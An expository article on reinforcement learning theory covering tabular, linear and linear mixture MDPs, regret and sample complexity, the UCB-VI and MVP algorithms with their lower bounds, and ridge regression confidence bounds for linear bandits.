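# Tabular, linear and linear mixture MDPs: the standard settings of sample-efficient reinforcement learning theory

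## Learning in a Markov decision process and how efficiency is measured

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A learner repeatedly takes an action, sees what happens and collects a reward, and looks for a way of acting that brings in as much reward as possible. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Go above human level, control robots and train language models to reason. Theorists ask how many tries a learner needs before it acts nearly optimally.

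Reinforcement learning theory usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and that action. Most proofs that an algorithm learns from few samples add one of three assumptions, which give the tabular MDP, the linear MDP and the linear mixture MDP. The definitions of value, regret and sample complexity are the same in all three.

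### The episodic MDP

Most of this literature works with episodes. The learner plays K episodes of H steps each, so T = KH steps in total. At step h it sees the state s, picks an action a and receives a reward rₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state s′ from a probability distribution Pₕ(·|s,a). Each new episode begins from a fresh starting state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the learner knows the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities Pₕ. This common simplification changes the theory very little.

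A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state at each step. It may randomize, but it never has to, because some deterministic policy is best from every state and step at once. Two functions measure how good a policy is:

- Vₕ^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in state s and following π.
- Qₕ^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and follows π only afterwards.

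A star marks the values of the best policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties each step to the next one:

Q⋆ₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + E[ V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) ], with s′ drawn from Pₕ(·|s,a)

V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q⋆ₕ(s,a)

V⋆ is zero after step H because the episode ends there, and anyone who knows P can compute V⋆ at every step by working backwards from the last step to the first.

The right-hand side of the Q equation can be applied to any guess of the next step's values, not just the true V⋆. Averaging the guess over next states and adding the reward gives a guess of the current step's values. This operation is called the Bellman backup. A learner does not know P, so it has to estimate the average from data. Nearly every algorithm for the three settings works by estimating Bellman backups and keeping track of how wrong the estimates might be.

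### A chain where moving right is hard

RiverSwim is a small example that has been a standard test of exploration since Strehl and Littman introduced it in 2008. The version in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) has six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5 from left to right, in a river that flows left. Swimming left always works. Swimming right moves the swimmer one state to the right with probability 0.35 (0.40 in state 0), and otherwise the swimmer stays put or drifts back. Choosing left in state 0 gives a reward of 5, choosing right in state 5 gives 10,000, and all other rewards are zero.

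Two changes make the arithmetic easy. Divide the rewards by 10,000, so that they are 0.0005 and 1, and let a failed stroke leave the swimmer in place. Swimming right in state 5 then simply keeps the swimmer there. Repeated Bellman backups give these optimal values, with rows counting the steps left in the episode:

| Steps left | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
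| 1 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0.3500 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.1225 | 0.9275 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0.0432 | 0.4043 | 1.6529 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.0161 | 0.1696 | 0.8413 | 2.4744 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.0079 | 0.0698 | 0.4047 | 1.4129 | 3.3583 | 6 |

In state 4 with three steps left, swimming right succeeds with probability 0.35 and leads to a state worth 2; it fails with probability 0.65 and leads back to a state worth 0.35. Its value is therefore 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.9275. The large reward spreads leftward by one state per backup and reaches state 0 only when six steps remain. Swimming right from state 0 is then worth 0.0079 and swimming left 0.0030. With five steps left, swimming right is worth 0.0018 and swimming left 0.0025. The best action in the same state thus depends on the step, which is why policies and values carry the index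 h.

With 200 steps per episode and a start in state 0, always swimming left earns 0.1. Always swimming right takes about 14 strokes on average to reach state 5 and then earns 1 per step, roughly 186 in all. A learner can get the small reward at once, but it gets the large one only after a long run of unrewarded strokes. If it flips a fair coin at every step, it needs about 800 steps on average to see state 5 for the first time, even if no episode boundary sends it back to the start. With twelve states it needs about 450,000. *Provable and Practical* (2023) uses a twelve-state version with 40 steps per episode to test linear methods as well.

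### Regret and sample complexity

Regret adds up what the learner loses while it learns. If πᵏ is the policy in episode k and s₁ᵏ the starting state, then

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V⋆₁(s₁ᵏ) − V₁^πᵏ(s₁ᵏ) ], summed over k = 1, …, K.

Regret over K episodes can never exceed HK, because the learner can lose at most H per episode. A swimmer who always goes left in the 200-step chain has a regret of about 186K. If regret grows in proportion to K, the learner never improves. If it grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero, and the best algorithms achieve this rate.

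Sample complexity is the number of episodes (or samples) a learner needs to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorists call such a guarantee PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Sample complexity does not count losses during learning, so it suits a training phase in which only the final policy matters. Regret is a better measure when mistakes during learning do harm, as they can in a system that treats patients.

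A regret bound converts easily into a sample complexity bound. If an algorithm runs for K episodes and we pick one of the K policies it played uniformly at random, the expected gap in value between this policy and the best one equals the expected regret divided by K. So if regret is at most C√K, the expected gap is at most C/√K, and K = C²/ε² episodes bring it down to ε. More generally, regret f·K^(1−α) gives a sample complexity of (f/ε)^(1/α) episodes, a formula that *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits to Jin and colleagues. The best tabular regret, of order √(H³SAK) with S states and A actions, therefore gives about H³SA/ε² episodes.

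Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends poorly on the confidence level. They use Markov's inequality to turn a bound on the expected gap into a high-probability bound, which multiplies the gap by 1/δ and hence the number of episodes by 1/δ². For 99% confidence, that is a factor of 10,000. The known lower bound for finding a good tabular policy grows only with log(1/δ), which is about 4.6 at the same confidence. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) matches this lower bound in some regimes. Theorists who care mainly about S, A, H and ε accept the loss. Chen and colleagues take δ = 1/log(SAH), so the loss adds only logarithmic factors.

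Some regret bounds are smaller on easier problems. With these bounds, the number of episodes it takes for average regret to drop below εδ is not always a good proxy for the number the learner needs to identify a good policy, according to *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Converting a PAC guarantee into a regret bound loses more. A learner that meets a PAC guarantee may perform badly for the first C/ε² episodes and then stay ε short of optimal in every later episode. Its regret over K episodes is then about HC/ε² + εK, and the best choice of ε, near K^(−1/3), leaves regret of order K^(2/3). *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) proves that a 1/ε² PAC bound alone cannot guarantee anything better. A √K regret bound, by contrast, yields the right dependence on ε, which is one reason regret bounds get more attention below.

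### Three ways of getting data

How hard learning is also depends on how the learner gets its data, and researchers distinguish three regimes.

A generative model is a simulator that lets the learner sample a next state from any state and action. In the river example, the learner can sample the result of swimming right from state 5 a thousand times without having to reach that state first. The samples are independent and the learner doesn't need to explore, so the only remaining problem is estimation.

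In online learning, the learner collects data only by playing episodes. To observe what happens in a given state, it must first reach that state, and it does not know in advance which states it can reach or how. Its data also depend on its own earlier choices, which rules out the simplest statistical tools. A learner with a generative model can imitate any online learner, so online learning is at least as hard as learning with a generative model, as Li (2025) points out in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*. The regret bounds for all three settings are for online learning.

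In offline learning, the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. If the data come from swimmers who always went left, they contain no information about the large reward, so no algorithm can learn about it from them. Offline guarantees therefore require assumptions about what the data cover.

### Why some structure is necessary

If the learner knows only that there are A actions and H steps, the environment could be a tree in which each sequence of H actions ends at its own leaf, with reward 1 at exactly one of the A^H leaves and 0 at the rest.

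Each episode inspects one leaf. A zero reward rules out that leaf but doesn't help tell the others apart, so no strategy beats trying the leaves one by one. If the reward is placed at random, the chance of finding it within n episodes is at most n/A^H, so finding it with probability 0.9 takes about 0.9·A^H episodes. With A = 2 and H = 20, there are 1,048,576 leaves, and the learner needs roughly a million episodes. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) gives a formal version with 2^H − 1 states and two actions, in which any algorithm needs on the order of 2^H samples to get within 0.5 of the optimum with probability 0.9.

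About A^H episodes are also enough, whatever the number of states. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhry and Ren's notes on a lecture by Sham Kakade, describes a method that Kearns, Mansour and Ng published in 2000. The learner plays uniformly random actions and reweights the returns it sees to estimate the value of every policy in some class F. It finds a policy within ε of the best in F from about A^H·log|F|/ε² samples. So A^H is roughly the number of episodes needed when nothing is assumed about the MDP.

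A long horizon alone does not make learning hard. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the example of a combination lock: a chain of H + 2 states where, at each position, one of two actions moves forward and the other leads to a dead end. Only the last position gives a reward. Random play opens the lock with probability 2^(−H), as in the tree. But a learner that remembers which action failed at which position needs at most H failed episodes, because each failure reveals the correct action at one position. The learner keeps returning to the same few states, where what it learned still applies, whereas in the tree a wrong turn at one node is no help at any other.

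The learner also needs to observe which state it is in, as it does by definition in an MDP. Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, constructed problems with only 2H states that require on the order of A^H/ε² episodes because the observations reveal almost nothing about the state.

A small number of observable states is therefore one kind of structure that makes learning feasible, and the tabular setting assumes it. But Go has so many states that a bound polynomial in S is useless, and a learner that works from camera images may never see the same state twice. In such problems, the learner must be able to use data about one state to learn about others, and the linear settings are the simplest that allow this.

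### The three settings and the conventions for comparing them

In a tabular MDP, S and A are finite and the unknown is a table of transition probabilities, with one row for each step, state and action. In a linear MDP, the learner knows a feature map φ that assigns d numbers to each state-action pair. Transition probabilities and rewards are linear in these features, and the unknown coefficients are d measures over next states and d reward weights. In a linear mixture MDP, the learner knows d candidate transition laws but not the d weights that combine them into the true one.

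The unknown is a table in a tabular MDP, a set of measures in a linear MDP, and d weights in a linear mixture MDP. Only the number of weights is independent of the number of states. The measures of a linear MDP can have infinitely many values, so it is not obvious that learning from few samples is possible in that setting.

Bounds from different papers can be compared only under the same conventions. Here, learning lasts K episodes of H steps, rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step, and transition laws may change from step to step. The notation Õ(·) hides constants and logarithmic factors, and "minimax optimal" means matching, up to those factors, the best possible guarantee on the hardest problem in a class. Foster and Rakhlin instead scale rewards so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so their regret bounds must be multiplied by H to match these conventions.

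Some papers assume that the transition law is the same at every step. Zamir and colleagues describe the usual way to extend such results to laws that vary by step, which is to make the step number part of the state. This multiplies the number of states by H, so a regret bound of √(H²SAK) becomes √(H³SAK).

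## Tabular MDPs: counting visits and matching the lower bound

In a tabular MDP, the learner must estimate a separate distribution over next states for every combination of step, state and action, called a cell. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are SAH cells, so 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps make 4,000. Data from one cell do not help estimate another, so the learner's knowledge of a cell depends only on how often it has visited that cell.

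A learner can settle permanently on a bad policy if it simply estimates each distribution by observed frequencies, plays the best policy for the estimated model, and repeats. For example, if the first few strokes to the right in the river chain all fail, swimming right never works in the estimated model. The learner then always swims left and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

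Optimism prevents this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of each action, larger for actions the learner has rarely tried, and picking the action with the highest total. If that total is accurate, the action is a good one, and if it is too high, the learner collects data where its estimate was poor and the bonus shrinks. Lai and Robbins introduced the idea in 1985 for the multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state and A actions of unknown average reward. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, used it in UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration), the first algorithm proven to match the best possible regret rate once K is large.

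### One episode of UCB-VI

Azar and colleagues assume that the transition law is the same at every step. Chen and colleagues give a version for laws that vary by step, which keeps separate counts for each step. Before each episode the learner goes through this routine:

1. Count the past visits to each cell, Nₕ(s,a), and how many of them led to each next state, Nₕ(s,a,s′).
2. Estimate the transition probabilities as P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) = Nₕ(s,a,s′) / Nₕ(s,a).
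3. Give each cell a bonus bₕ(s,a) of order H/√Nₕ(s,a), times a logarithmic factor.
4. Plan backwards, starting from V̂ = 0 after the last step:
 Q̂ₕ(s,a) = min{ rₕ(s,a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) + bₕ(s,a), H }, summed over s′
 V̂ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q̂ₕ(s,a)
5. Play the episode, always choosing the action with the largest Q̂.

The fourth step is a Bellman backup that uses P̂ in place of P and adds a bonus. A cell the learner has never visited gets Q̂ = H, the largest possible value. In the river, backward planning spreads this high value leftward one state per step, as it did the true reward, so the swimmer heads for the unexplored end. Planning takes about as much computation per episode as solving a known MDP of the same size.

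### Why the estimate is optimistic

The proof requires that, with high probability, V̂ₕ(s) ≥ V⋆ₕ(s) for every state and step. This follows by induction backwards from the end of the episode, where both values are zero.

Assume V̂ₕ₊₁ ≥ V⋆ₕ₊₁. Replacing V̂ₕ₊₁ by V⋆ₕ₊₁ in the backup can only lower the result, so it is enough to show that the average of V⋆ₕ₊₁ under P̂, plus the bonus, is at least its average under P. Because V⋆ₕ₊₁ does not depend on the learner's data, its average under P̂ is an average of N independent draws between 0 and H. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is within about H/√N of the true mean, up to a logarithmic factor. The bonus covers this gap, so Q̂ₕ ≥ Q⋆ₕ and V̂ₕ ≥ V⋆ₕ, and the same argument then applies at step h−1.

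Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's UCRL2 algorithm of 2010 built confidence regions around each row of transition probabilities. A row has S entries, and controlling the error in all of them adds a factor of √S to the regret bound. Azar and colleagues avoided this factor by bounding only the error in one average, the expected value of the next state. Their regret bound grows like √S, where UCRL2's grows like S.

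### Regret is at most a sum of bonuses

Since V̂₁ᵏ, the estimate in episode k, is at least V⋆₁, the regret is at most the sum over episodes of V̂₁ᵏ(s₁ᵏ) − V₁^πᵏ(s₁ᵏ). The learner can't compute V⋆, but both terms of this difference follow the same policy πᵏ, which makes the difference easy to unroll. At each step the estimate exceeds the true value of the policy by at most

- the bonus,
- the estimation error, which is the average of V̂ₕ₊₁ under P̂ minus its average under P,
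- and the expected excess at the next step.

Repeating this through the episode leaves a sum of bonuses and estimation errors over the cells the learner visited, plus mean-zero noise that adds little.

The estimation error is hard to bound because V̂ₕ₊₁ and P̂ both come from the learner's data, so they are not independent. Azar and colleagues split V̂ₕ₊₁ into V⋆ₕ₊₁ and the remainder V̂ₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁. The error from V⋆ₕ₊₁ is at most another bonus. The remainder shrinks as the estimates improve and is the source of the burn-in.

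What is left is to add up the bonuses. The n-th visit to a cell costs about H/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. In K episodes the learner makes KH visits spread over SAH cells, and the total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, with K/(SA) in each cell. The sum of 1/√N is then at most

SAH × 2√(K/(SA)) = 2H√(SAK).

Multiplying by H gives regret of order H²√(SAK), or √(H⁴SAK). Theorists call this a pigeonhole argument because the bonus is large only in cells the learner has rarely visited, each visit to a cell shrinks its bonus, and there are only SAH cells.

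### How variance saves a factor √H

The bonus H/√N allows for next-state values that range from 0 to H, but they often vary much less. Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of an average by about σ/√N + H/N, where σ² is the variance of a single draw. UCB-VI with a Bernstein bonus replaces σ² with an estimate, the variance of V̂ₕ₊₁ under P̂.

This helps because the variance cannot be large at every step. If πᵏ is the policy in play, the law of total variance states that the expected sum, over the steps of an episode, of the variances of the next state's value equals the variance of the episode's total reward. To see why, look at the quantity

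V^π ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) + rₕ(sₕ,aₕ) − V^π ₕ(sₕ),

the change in the expected total reward that comes from learning the next state. Given the past it has mean zero, so the changes at different steps are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The sum itself telescopes to the total reward minus V₁^π(s₁). The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H².

If a single coin flip at the first step decides whether every later step pays 1 or 0, the variance is about H²/4 at that step and zero afterwards. If a fresh flip at each step decides whether the next state pays 1, the variance is 1/4 at each step. No environment has variance of order H² at all H steps, which is the case the Hoeffding bonus guards against.

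By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of σ/√N over all visits is at most the square root of (sum of 1/N) × (sum of σ²). The first sum is at most 2SAH·log₂K by another pigeonhole count, and the second is of order KH². This gives a regret bound of order √(SAH³K) up to a logarithmic factor, which is smaller than the Hoeffding rate by a factor of √H.

Suppose S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10, and the total reward is at most 10. To find a policy within ε = 1 of the best, the formula SAH³/ε² gives 400,000 episodes, before constants and logarithms. Spread evenly, these give 1,000 visits to each combination of state, action and step. A Hoeffding bonus is about 10/√1,000 ≈ 0.32 per step, or 3.2 per episode. By the law of total variance, the variances at the ten steps add up to at most 100, or 10 per step on average. A bonus based on this variance is √(10/1,000) = 0.1 per step, or 1 per episode, which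 matches the target.

A function that is larger everywhere can still have a smaller variance, so V̂ₕ₊₁ ≥ V⋆ₕ₊₁ no longer guarantees a large enough bonus, and the backward induction fails. Azar and colleagues fixed this by adding a third term to the bonus. Chen and colleagues use a simpler fix from later work, choosing constants so that the sum of the backup and its bonus never decreases when the next-step values increase. The induction then works without the third term.

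### The matching lower bound

No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret below √(SAH³K), up to a constant. Jin and colleagues (2018) and Domingues and colleagues (2021) established this bound, and Chen and colleagues proved it with a family of two-state problems.

The learner receives reward 1 for each step in state 1 and no reward in state 0, which it can never leave. Each action in state 1 leads to state 0 with probability about 1/H, but at each step one action, unknown to the learner, has a slightly smaller probability, 1/H − ε/H². (The full construction also has a default action whose probability is halfway between the two.) A wrong choice raises the probability of falling into state 0 by about ε/H², and a fall loses up to H steps of reward, so a wrong choice lowers the expected return by about ε/H. Wrong choices throughout an episode lower it by about ε.

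With H = 10 and ε = 1, the learner has to tell a 10% chance of falling from a 9% chance. These probabilities differ by ε/H² and each trial has variance of about 1/H, so the learner needs on the order of (1/H)/(ε/H²)² = H³/ε² trials per action, or 1,000 here. The upper bound uses the same number of visits per cell. The secret action differs from step to step, but one episode provides a trial at every step the learner reaches in state 1, and the learner is still in state 1 at the last step with probability roughly 1/e. The learner therefore needs on the order of AH³/ε² episodes for a single two-state problem. With fewer, it still picks a wrong action at least a third of the time, averaged over the possible secret actions.

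The factor S comes from using S/2 independent copies of this problem and starting each episode in a random one. What the learner finds out in one copy doesn't help in the others. Setting ε to about √(SAH³/K) makes the problem just too hard to solve in K episodes, so the regret is of order εK = √(SAH³K). For small K, the bound is HK instead.

The best rate with a generative model is also SAH³/ε² episodes' worth of samples, so exploration increases the worst-case number of samples needed to learn a tabular MDP by at most constant and logarithmic factors.

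### Burn-in

UCB-VI's full regret bound is Õ(√(SAH³K) + S²AH³). The second term does not grow with K, but it is larger than the first until K reaches about S³AH³. The number of episodes before a guarantee becomes optimal is called its burn-in. In the example, the burn-in is 4 billion episodes, by which time the learner is already within 0.01 of the best policy. The bound guarantees ε = 1 only once S²AH³/K falls below 1, which takes 40 million episodes, a hundred times the 400,000 that the leading term suggests.

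The extra term comes from the remainder in the estimation error, which involves V̂ₕ₊₁ − V⋆ₕ₊₁. This difference depends on the data, so the proof bounds the error of each next-state probability separately, which introduces a factor of S that the bound for V⋆ avoids. Early on, V̂ is far above V⋆, so the remainder is not small.

Discounted MDPs, where play never restarts and a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much, have the same problem. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) adapts UCB-VI to this setting and matches the lower bound of √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5, but only once T is of order S³A²/(1−γ)⁴.

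Zhang, Chen, Lee and Du removed the burn-in for episodic problems in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. They analyzed MVP (monotonic value propagation), a close relative of UCB-VI proposed in an earlier paper in 2021. Their argument starts by observing that P̂ₕ depends only on transitions at step h, while V̂ₕ₊₁ depends only on transitions at later steps. If the number of visits to each cell at each time were fixed in advance, the two would be independent, and the standard inequalities would apply to V̂ₕ₊₁ directly.

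Because the visit counts are not fixed in advance, one can prove the bound for each possible history of counts and add up the failure probabilities. This loosens the bound by roughly the logarithm of the number of histories, and for UCB-VI that number grows exponentially with K. MVP therefore updates its estimates only when the number of visits to some cell reaches a power of two. Each cell triggers at most about log₂K updates, so the number of possible update histories falls to at most (4SAHK)^(SAH·log₂K + 1). Its logarithm is SAH times logarithmic factors, which the leading term can absorb. MVP's regret is therefore Õ(min{√(SAH³K), HK}) for every K, and 400,000 episodes is the right order of magnitude for the example after all.

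According to Chen and colleagues, MVP is still the only online algorithm with such a guarantee, which covers episodic problems whose transition law may change from step to step. Nobody has yet removed the burn-in for laws that stay the same at every step or for discounted problems. Nor does anyone know whether UCB-VI wastes samples early on or whether the S²AH³ term comes only from the proof. MVP also rarely changes its policy, a practical advantage where deploying a new policy is expensive.

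The Õ notation hides very large constants. In Chen and colleagues' proof, the factor in MVP's bound starts with 40,000(log₂K)³. For the example above, at 99% confidence, the bound stays above the trivial HK until K passes 10^16. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) derives smaller constants for UCB-VI. With the step number included in the state, its bound drops below HK at around 2 × 10^14 episodes, about a hundred times sooner than MVP's bound. Both algorithms probably need far fewer episodes in practice.

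In experiments by Drago and colleagues on random MDPs with 3 states and 3 actions, UCB-VI with the Bernstein bonus had much lower regret than MVP. On a five-state version of RiverSwim, MVP's regret was still growing linearly at the end of the run, and the refined constants cut UCB-VI's regret almost in half. These results are a good reason to prefer UCB-VI on small problems, but they don't test the case MVP was designed for, with many states and few episodes. The random-MDP runs lasted at least 100,000 episodes, while the burn-in condition for 3 states and 10 steps amounts to about 8,000.

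### Learning without a model

UCB-VI and MVP are model-based: they store an estimate of the transition probabilities, which takes S²AH numbers, or 400,000 in the example. Q-learning is model-free and stores only the SAH values of Q̂, or 4,000 numbers. After each step it moves one entry toward what it has just seen:

Q̂ₕ(s,a) ← (1 − η)·Q̂ₕ(s,a) + η·[ rₕ(s,a) + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) + b ]

Jin and colleagues proved the first regret bound of order √K for this method in 2018. They set η = (H+1)/(H+n) at the n-th visit to a cell. An ordinary average, with η = 1/n, would give old observations equal weight even though they rest on outdated values of V̂ₕ₊₁. The larger η puts most of the weight on roughly the latest 1/H of the visits. An error then grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H each time it passes to the previous step, and by at most (1 + 1/H)^H < e over the whole episode. But the learner effectively uses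 only n/H of its n observations, so the bonus has to be of order √(H³/n) instead of √(H²/n), and the regret rises to √(H⁵SAK). In the example this means about 40 million episodes.

| Method | Regret, up to logarithms | Optimal from |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI, Hoeffding bonus | √(H⁴SAK) for large K | never |
| UCB-VI, Bernstein bonus | √(H³SAK) + S²AH³ | K ≈ S³AH³ |
| MVP | min{√(H³SAK), HK} | K = 1 |
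| Q-learning, Hoeffding bonus | √(H⁵SAK) | never |
| Q-learning, Bernstein bonus | √(H⁴SAK) for large K | never |
| Q-learning with variance reduction | √(H³SAK) for large K | K ≈ SA × a power of H |
| Lower bound | min{√(H³SAK), HK} | |

Q-learning needs more than a Bernstein bonus to be optimal. The variance-reduced versions also keep a slowly changing reference estimate of V⋆, which they can average over all the data, and use recent data only for the small difference between the current estimate and the reference. Their burn-in grows linearly with S, compared with S³ for UCB-VI, so they are still optimal only once K is large enough. It is an open question whether a model-free method can be optimal for every K while keeping its small memory.

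### Why theorists keep studying tables

Chen and colleagues devote almost their whole monograph to tabular MDPs because they are the cleanest setting for finding exact limits, and regard them as a necessary first step toward sharp results for richer models. Even in this setting, the right power of H for online learning was in dispute until 2017, and an optimal guarantee for every K came only in 2023. Tabular MDPs are also a special case of the linear models, with one feature per cell.

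But an algorithm designed for a more general setting can do badly on tabular MDPs. He et al. calculate that a linear mixture algorithm run on a discounted tabular MDP has regret of order S²A√T/(1−γ)^1.5, against √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 for their own method. With 100 states and 4 actions, the first is 2,000 times the second. Sharp tabular results are a useful check on how much a more general theory loses in the tabular case.

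Because the tabular setting assumes nothing about how states relate, the lower bound grows with S, and no algorithm can avoid this growth. If a state consists of 30 on/off switches, there are about a billion states. With 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula SAH³/ε² gives about 4 trillion episodes for ε = 1.

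## Linear regression on data the learner chose itself

In the example with 30 on/off switches, suppose that each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward when it is on. The rewards of all billion states then depend on the same 30 unknown numbers, so an observation from any state helps to estimate them. Linear regression can recover these numbers, but its textbook guarantees assume that the data were not chosen in response to earlier outcomes, whereas the learner uses earlier outcomes to decide what data to collect next.

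The simplest problem with this difficulty is the linear bandit, an MDP with H = 1. There are no next states to predict, and the number of rounds T equals the number of episodes K. In each round the learner sees a set of actions, each described by a feature vector φ of d numbers with length at most 1. It picks one and receives the reward

y = φᵀθ⋆ + η,

where θ⋆ is an unknown vector of length at most B and η is noise. Li and colleagues used this kind of model in 2010 to recommend news articles to individual readers.

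### Ridge regression and the Gram matrix

After n rounds, ridge regression estimates θ⋆ by the vector θ that minimizes

Σᵢ (φᵢᵀθ − yᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖², summed over i = 1, …, n.

The penalty λ > 0 gives the problem a unique answer even when the learner has no data in some direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form:

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ, with Λ = λI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The d × d matrix Λ is the Gram matrix, and it records how much the learner has seen in each direction. From it we get the uncertainty norm of any feature vector x,

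u(x) = √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x),

which most papers write as ‖x‖_Λ⁻¹. If the features are fixed in advance and the noise terms are independent with standard deviation R, the prediction xᵀθ̂ has a standard deviation of at most R·u(x).

Suppose d = 2 and λ = 1, and the first eight actions all have the feature vector φ = (1, 0). Then Λ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The uncertainty norm is √(1/9) = 1/3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, where the learner has no data. For the diagonal direction x = (1/√2, 1/√2), it is √(½·1/9 + ½·1) ≈ 0.745. If the eight rewards average 0.9, then θ̂ = (7.2/9, 0) = (0.8, 0). The penalty shrinks the first coordinate from 0.9 to 0.8 and keeps the second at zero.

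Now let the ninth action point along the diagonal.

| Direction | Uncertainty after 8 observations | After the ninth, on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | 0.333 | 0.327 |
| Second axis | 1 | 0.824 |
| Diagonal | 0.745 | 0.598 |

The learner has still never played the second axis alone, but it now has a better estimate of the second coefficient. It already had a good estimate of the first, so a reward that mixes the two is informative about the second. A table of visit counts cannot transfer information this way.

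### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

When the features are fixed in advance and the noise is Gaussian, the textbook interval around the prediction xᵀθ̂ has half-width R·u(x)·√(2 log(2/δ)), apart from a small correction for the penalty. It covers the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

The average of the observed rewards can be a biased estimate of an action's mean when the learner uses earlier rewards to decide what to try next. Suppose an action pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its mean is 0. The learner tries it once, and tries it a second time only if the first reward is +1. The average reward it records is −1 with probability 1/2, and 0 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, so its expected value is −1/4. Each individual reward is unbiased, but the average is biased because the learner takes a second sample only when the first is high.

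Lattimore (2023) showed in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* that the error can be much worse with two features. In one simulation both true coefficients are zero, so the outcomes are noise. The second feature is always 1. Each round, the first feature is set to minus the estimate of the second coefficient obtained by assuming that the first coefficient is 1. Under this false assumption the predicted next outcome is zero, which is also the prediction under the true coefficients, so the data barely distinguish the two hypotheses. After 100,000 observations, the least-squares estimate of the first coefficient was near 1 across 1,000 runs.

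Lattimore's formulas give an uncertainty norm of about 0.29 for the first coefficient in this example. An ordinary 95% interval therefore extends about 0.8 on each side of the estimate and does not contain the true value.

*Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) lists three earlier papers whose proofs fail to account for how the learner's later actions depend on its earlier data.

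### The self-normalized bound

The error of ridge regression has two sources. Substituting y = φᵀθ⋆ + η into the closed form gives

θ̂ − θ⋆ = Λ⁻¹Z − λΛ⁻¹θ⋆, with Z = Σᵢ φᵢηᵢ.

The second term comes from the penalty and is easy to bound. The vector Z is the accumulated noise, and everything depends on how large it can get. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all n at once,

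ZᵀΛ⁻¹Z ≤ R²·[ 2 log(1/δ) + log(det Λ / λᵈ) ].

- The left side measures the noise relative to the amount of data. A large Z is harmless in a direction where Λ is also large. Because Λ contains the same features as Z, this is called a self-normalized bound.
- R is the size of the noise. The theorem requires the noise to be conditionally R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that E[exp(cη)] ≤ exp(c²R²/2) for every number c, given everything that happened before, including the chosen action. Zero-mean noise that stays within an interval of length 2R satisfies this.
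- The term 2 log(1/δ) is the price of confidence, and is about 6 for δ = 0.05.
- det Λ / λᵈ is the factor by which the data have increased the determinant of the Gram matrix. In the example with eight observations it is 9. For features of length at most 1, its logarithm is at most d·log(1 + n/(λd)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a confidence interval for every feature vector x at the same time:

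|xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ⋆| ≤ β·u(x), with β = R√(2 log(1/δ) + log(det Λ / λᵈ)) + √λ·B.

Equivalently, θ⋆ lies in an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. In Lattimore's simulation, the interval extends about 1.3 on each side of the estimate even without the B term, so it includes the true value of zero.

### How the proof handles dependence

Fix a vector x and, after n observations, consider

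Mₙ(x) = exp( xᵀZₙ/R − ½ Σᵢ (xᵀφᵢ)² ).

Mₙ(x) starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies it by exp(cη/R − c²/2), where c = xᵀφ. The learner can choose φ in any way, as long as it does so before seeing the noise η. Then c is known when η is drawn, and the sub-Gaussian condition makes the expected factor at most 1. Mₙ(x) is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected value, given the past, never rises.

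The probability that a nonnegative supermartingale starting at 1 ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the process is stopped the first time it reaches 1/δ, its expected value is still at most 1, so Markov's inequality gives the result. This holds for all rounds at once, so the proof doesn't need a union bound over rounds, which added a logarithmic factor in earlier proofs.

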